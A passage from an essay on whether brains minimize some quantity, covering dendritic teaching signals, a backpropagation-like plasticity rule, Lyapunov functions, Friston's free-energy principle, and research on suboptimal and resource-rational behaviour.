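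In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) looked for similar signals in the mouse premotor area where others had done the attractor experiments. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts and then moved both spouts to the right, so that a mouse aiming for the right spout often hit the left one. After 54% of these misses, the mouse immediately tried again in the correct direction. The topmost dendrites of certain neurons were especially active when the mouse tried again, but not when it gave up.

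A plain error signal should have appeared after both kinds of miss. The activity also peaked about a fifth of a second after the second lick landed, too late to have caused that lick. Scheib and colleagues suggest that the activity may be a teaching signal sent to the neurons responsible for the movement. They did not interfere with the activity, so it could have some other function.

At the level of single synapses, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested a rule that approximates backpropagation without any separate error signal:

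Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

Here x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons. The minus sign marks an early phase, when the network is predicting, and the plus sign marks a later phase, when the true outcome arrives. If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, a rise in both neurons gives 4 − 1 = 3, a fall in both gives −3, and steady activity at either level gives 0. Under the traditional Hebbian view, that neurons which fire together strengthen their connections, steady high activity should produce the most strengthening.

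The researchers stimulated slices of mouse hippocampus for a fifth of a second at a time. When the activity doubled halfway through, the synapses' responses grew by 42% on average, and when it halved, they shrank by 27%. Steady activity, low or high, had no significant effect. These results fit the rule well and the Hebbian prediction badly. But the researchers supplied the rise and fall themselves, in tissue that had nothing to predict, so the results don't show that a living cortex produces the two phases the rule needs.

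If the rule operates in living brains, the cortex could reduce its errors without any neuron's firing representing the error. The error would exist only as a difference in neural activity between two moments.

Randall O'Reilly, who worked on the slice experiment, argues in his textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* (2026) that no other method of learning comes close to gradient descent. The claim is hard to dispute for machines. It gives some reason to expect that evolution produced a version of gradient descent, but evolution could also have produced a worse method that was easier to grow.

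### Lyapunov functions

A different argument that brains minimize something requires no facts about synapses. In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that one can prove a system stable by finding a quantity that is zero at its resting state, positive everywhere nearby, and always falling as the system moves. Later mathematicians proved the converse, that if a system reliably returns to a set of states and stays close to it after small pushes, such a quantity exists throughout the basin of attraction under standard conditions (chiefly that the system's law of motion is smooth enough).

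The single unit from earlier whose activation always settles at 2 is an easy case. It minimises the distance between its activation and 2, though it has no means of measuring that distance.

So any optimizing system in Flint's sense that meets these conditions minimizes some quantity, as does a ball in a valley. Showing that a brain minimizes some quantity or other therefore shows only that it has attractors.

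The quantity isn't unique either. Consider a system with two variables that spirals in towards zero:

dx/dt = −x − 2y

dy/dt = 2x − y

Both x² + y² and x² + 2y² fall along every path, but they rank states differently. The state x = 1.2, y = 0 scores 1.44 on both. The state x = 0, y = 1 scores 1 on the first and 2 on the second, so it is better by the first measure and worse by the second. An observer who knew this system's motion perfectly would therefore still have no single preference ordering to put into Yudkowsky's formula. Real circuits also present a practical difficulty. According to *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (2021), it has remained hard to test rigorously which proposed function, if any, a neural circuit performs.

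The spiral is also a problem for a test that Marblestone and colleagues proposed. They expected synapses that minimize a cost function to show little circling. This system circles a great deal, and ordinary gradient descent can't produce its motion, yet Shoji and colleagues' theorem shows that it can be written as natural gradient descent. Little circling would therefore support ordinary gradient descent, but a lot of it wouldn't rule out that the synapses minimize some quantity.

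### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a specific quantity. His free-energy principle holds that anything that lasts as a distinct system, such as a cell or a brain, behaves as if it were minimizing its free energy. The term comes from physics, but here it means a statistical quantity:

F = average of log₂[q(cause) / p(cause, sensation)]

In this formula, q is the system's current estimate of what is causing its sensations, and p is its model of how likely each combination of cause and sensation is. The average weights each cause by its probability under q.

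Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. In its model, a cat is nearby 10% of the time, and otherwise there is only wind. A cat causes a rustle with a probability of 0.8 and wind with a probability of 0.2. If the mouse keeps its original estimate of 10% for the cat, then

F = 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.08) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.18) = 2.12 bits

If the mouse raises its estimate to 31%, the value given by Bayes' theorem, F falls to 1.94 bits. That is the lowest value the mouse can reach by revising its estimate, and it equals the improbability of the rustle, measured in bits. To lower F further with the same model, the mouse has to change what it senses, for instance by moving somewhere quieter. Perception and action can therefore both reduce F.

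Critics argue that Friston's free-energy principle is empty. They would be right if it meant only that lasting systems minimize something, because the converse of Lyapunov's theorem already implies this. Friston claims more, because free energy is defined using a model of the causes of sensation. But this additional claim has little content if an observer may choose the model after watching the behaviour.

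In a well-known puzzle, an animal that wanted only to avoid surprises could sit in a dark, silent room. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) answered that real animals expect to eat and explore, so a dark room would soon surprise them. The answer is consistent, but one could also explain an animal that stayed in the room by crediting it with a model in which it expects the dark.

Friston largely accepts that no experiment could refute the free energy principle. He compares it to the principle of least action, which physicists use to build theories but don't test on its own. Experiments can test particular theories built with the free energy principle, such as predictive coding, in which some neurons signal the difference between expected and actual input. This is a fair defence, but it means that any evidence about brains has to come from testing those theories, not from the principle itself.

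Other critics have nearly the opposite complaint, that the free energy principle applies too narrowly. Aguilera and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined simple linear systems and found that the principle's mathematical conditions held only in a narrow range of cases. Those cases lacked the asymmetry between sensing and acting typical of living things. If this is right, the principle has some content but may not apply to animals.

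*Beyond the reducing valve* suggests treating free energy as one powerful class of objective among many that the brain might have. That seems the most useful approach, since researchers can then compare it with its rivals. A brain that minimizes free energy might still behave badly, because low free energy is good for a mouse, for example, only if the mouse's model of cats is accurate.

### Suboptimal behaviour and limited resources

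The claim that brains behave optimally is the easiest to test, and it often fails. Movement used to be one of its best examples. Marblestone and colleagues cite evidence that people move in ways that save energy and limit the risk of injury, and they take this as a hint that the brain has learned optimal strategies.

De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle coordination is habitual rather than optimal*, tested how people use their muscles when the best strategy changes. They recorded electrical activity from people's wrist muscles and used it to control a simulated wrist. When the researchers disabled one muscle in the simulation, people could have relied on the muscles that still helped, but they worked all their wrist muscles harder, in roughly the usual pattern, including ones that were no use. People also kept using a muscle after the researchers made its simulated force unreliable.

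This counts against optimality and against the idea that the brain calculates which combination of muscles takes the least effort for each movement. The brain may still have improved the habitual pattern gradually over years with a normal wrist, just as the overtrained rat's lever pressing was once a good way to get food.

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews a large literature on perception and describes eight classes of failure. For example, people set poor thresholds for deciding whether they saw something, trade speed against accuracy badly, misjudge their own confidence, and give the wrong weights to different sources of evidence. Rahnev and Denison recommend that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build detailed models of how people decide.

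Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, reply that the usual standard ignores the time and computing power that thinking takes. They compare a person with the best strategy that a brain with limited amounts of both could carry out. Suppose a person judges a blurry picture by going with the majority of their glances. Each glance points to the right answer 70% of the time and takes half a point off their score, and a right answer earns 10 points.

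| Glances | Chance of being right | Net points if a right answer earns 10 | Net points if a right answer earns 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 6.3 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 5.9 | 14.2 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 5.2 | 14.0 |

For 10 points, taking a single glance is best, even though it gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Someone who judged only accuracy would call a person who did this careless.

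A researcher could excuse any mistake by inventing a suitable cost. Resource rationality would then be as flexible as a free energy with an adjustable model. It becomes testable once the cost is fixed independently of the mistakes. If the cost stays at half a point, doubling the prize should make people take more glances, with five slightly better than three. A person who still took only one would be suboptimal even by this more lenient standard.

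The same test would suit de Rugy and colleagues' result. Keeping a familiar muscle pattern may be sensible if a new one is slow to learn, but then people should switch when the benefit is large enough and lasts long enough. Even if they did, their brains wouldn't have to represent the learning time or the benefit. Evolution or earlier practice could have left them with a rule for when to switch, which they could follow without calculating either.
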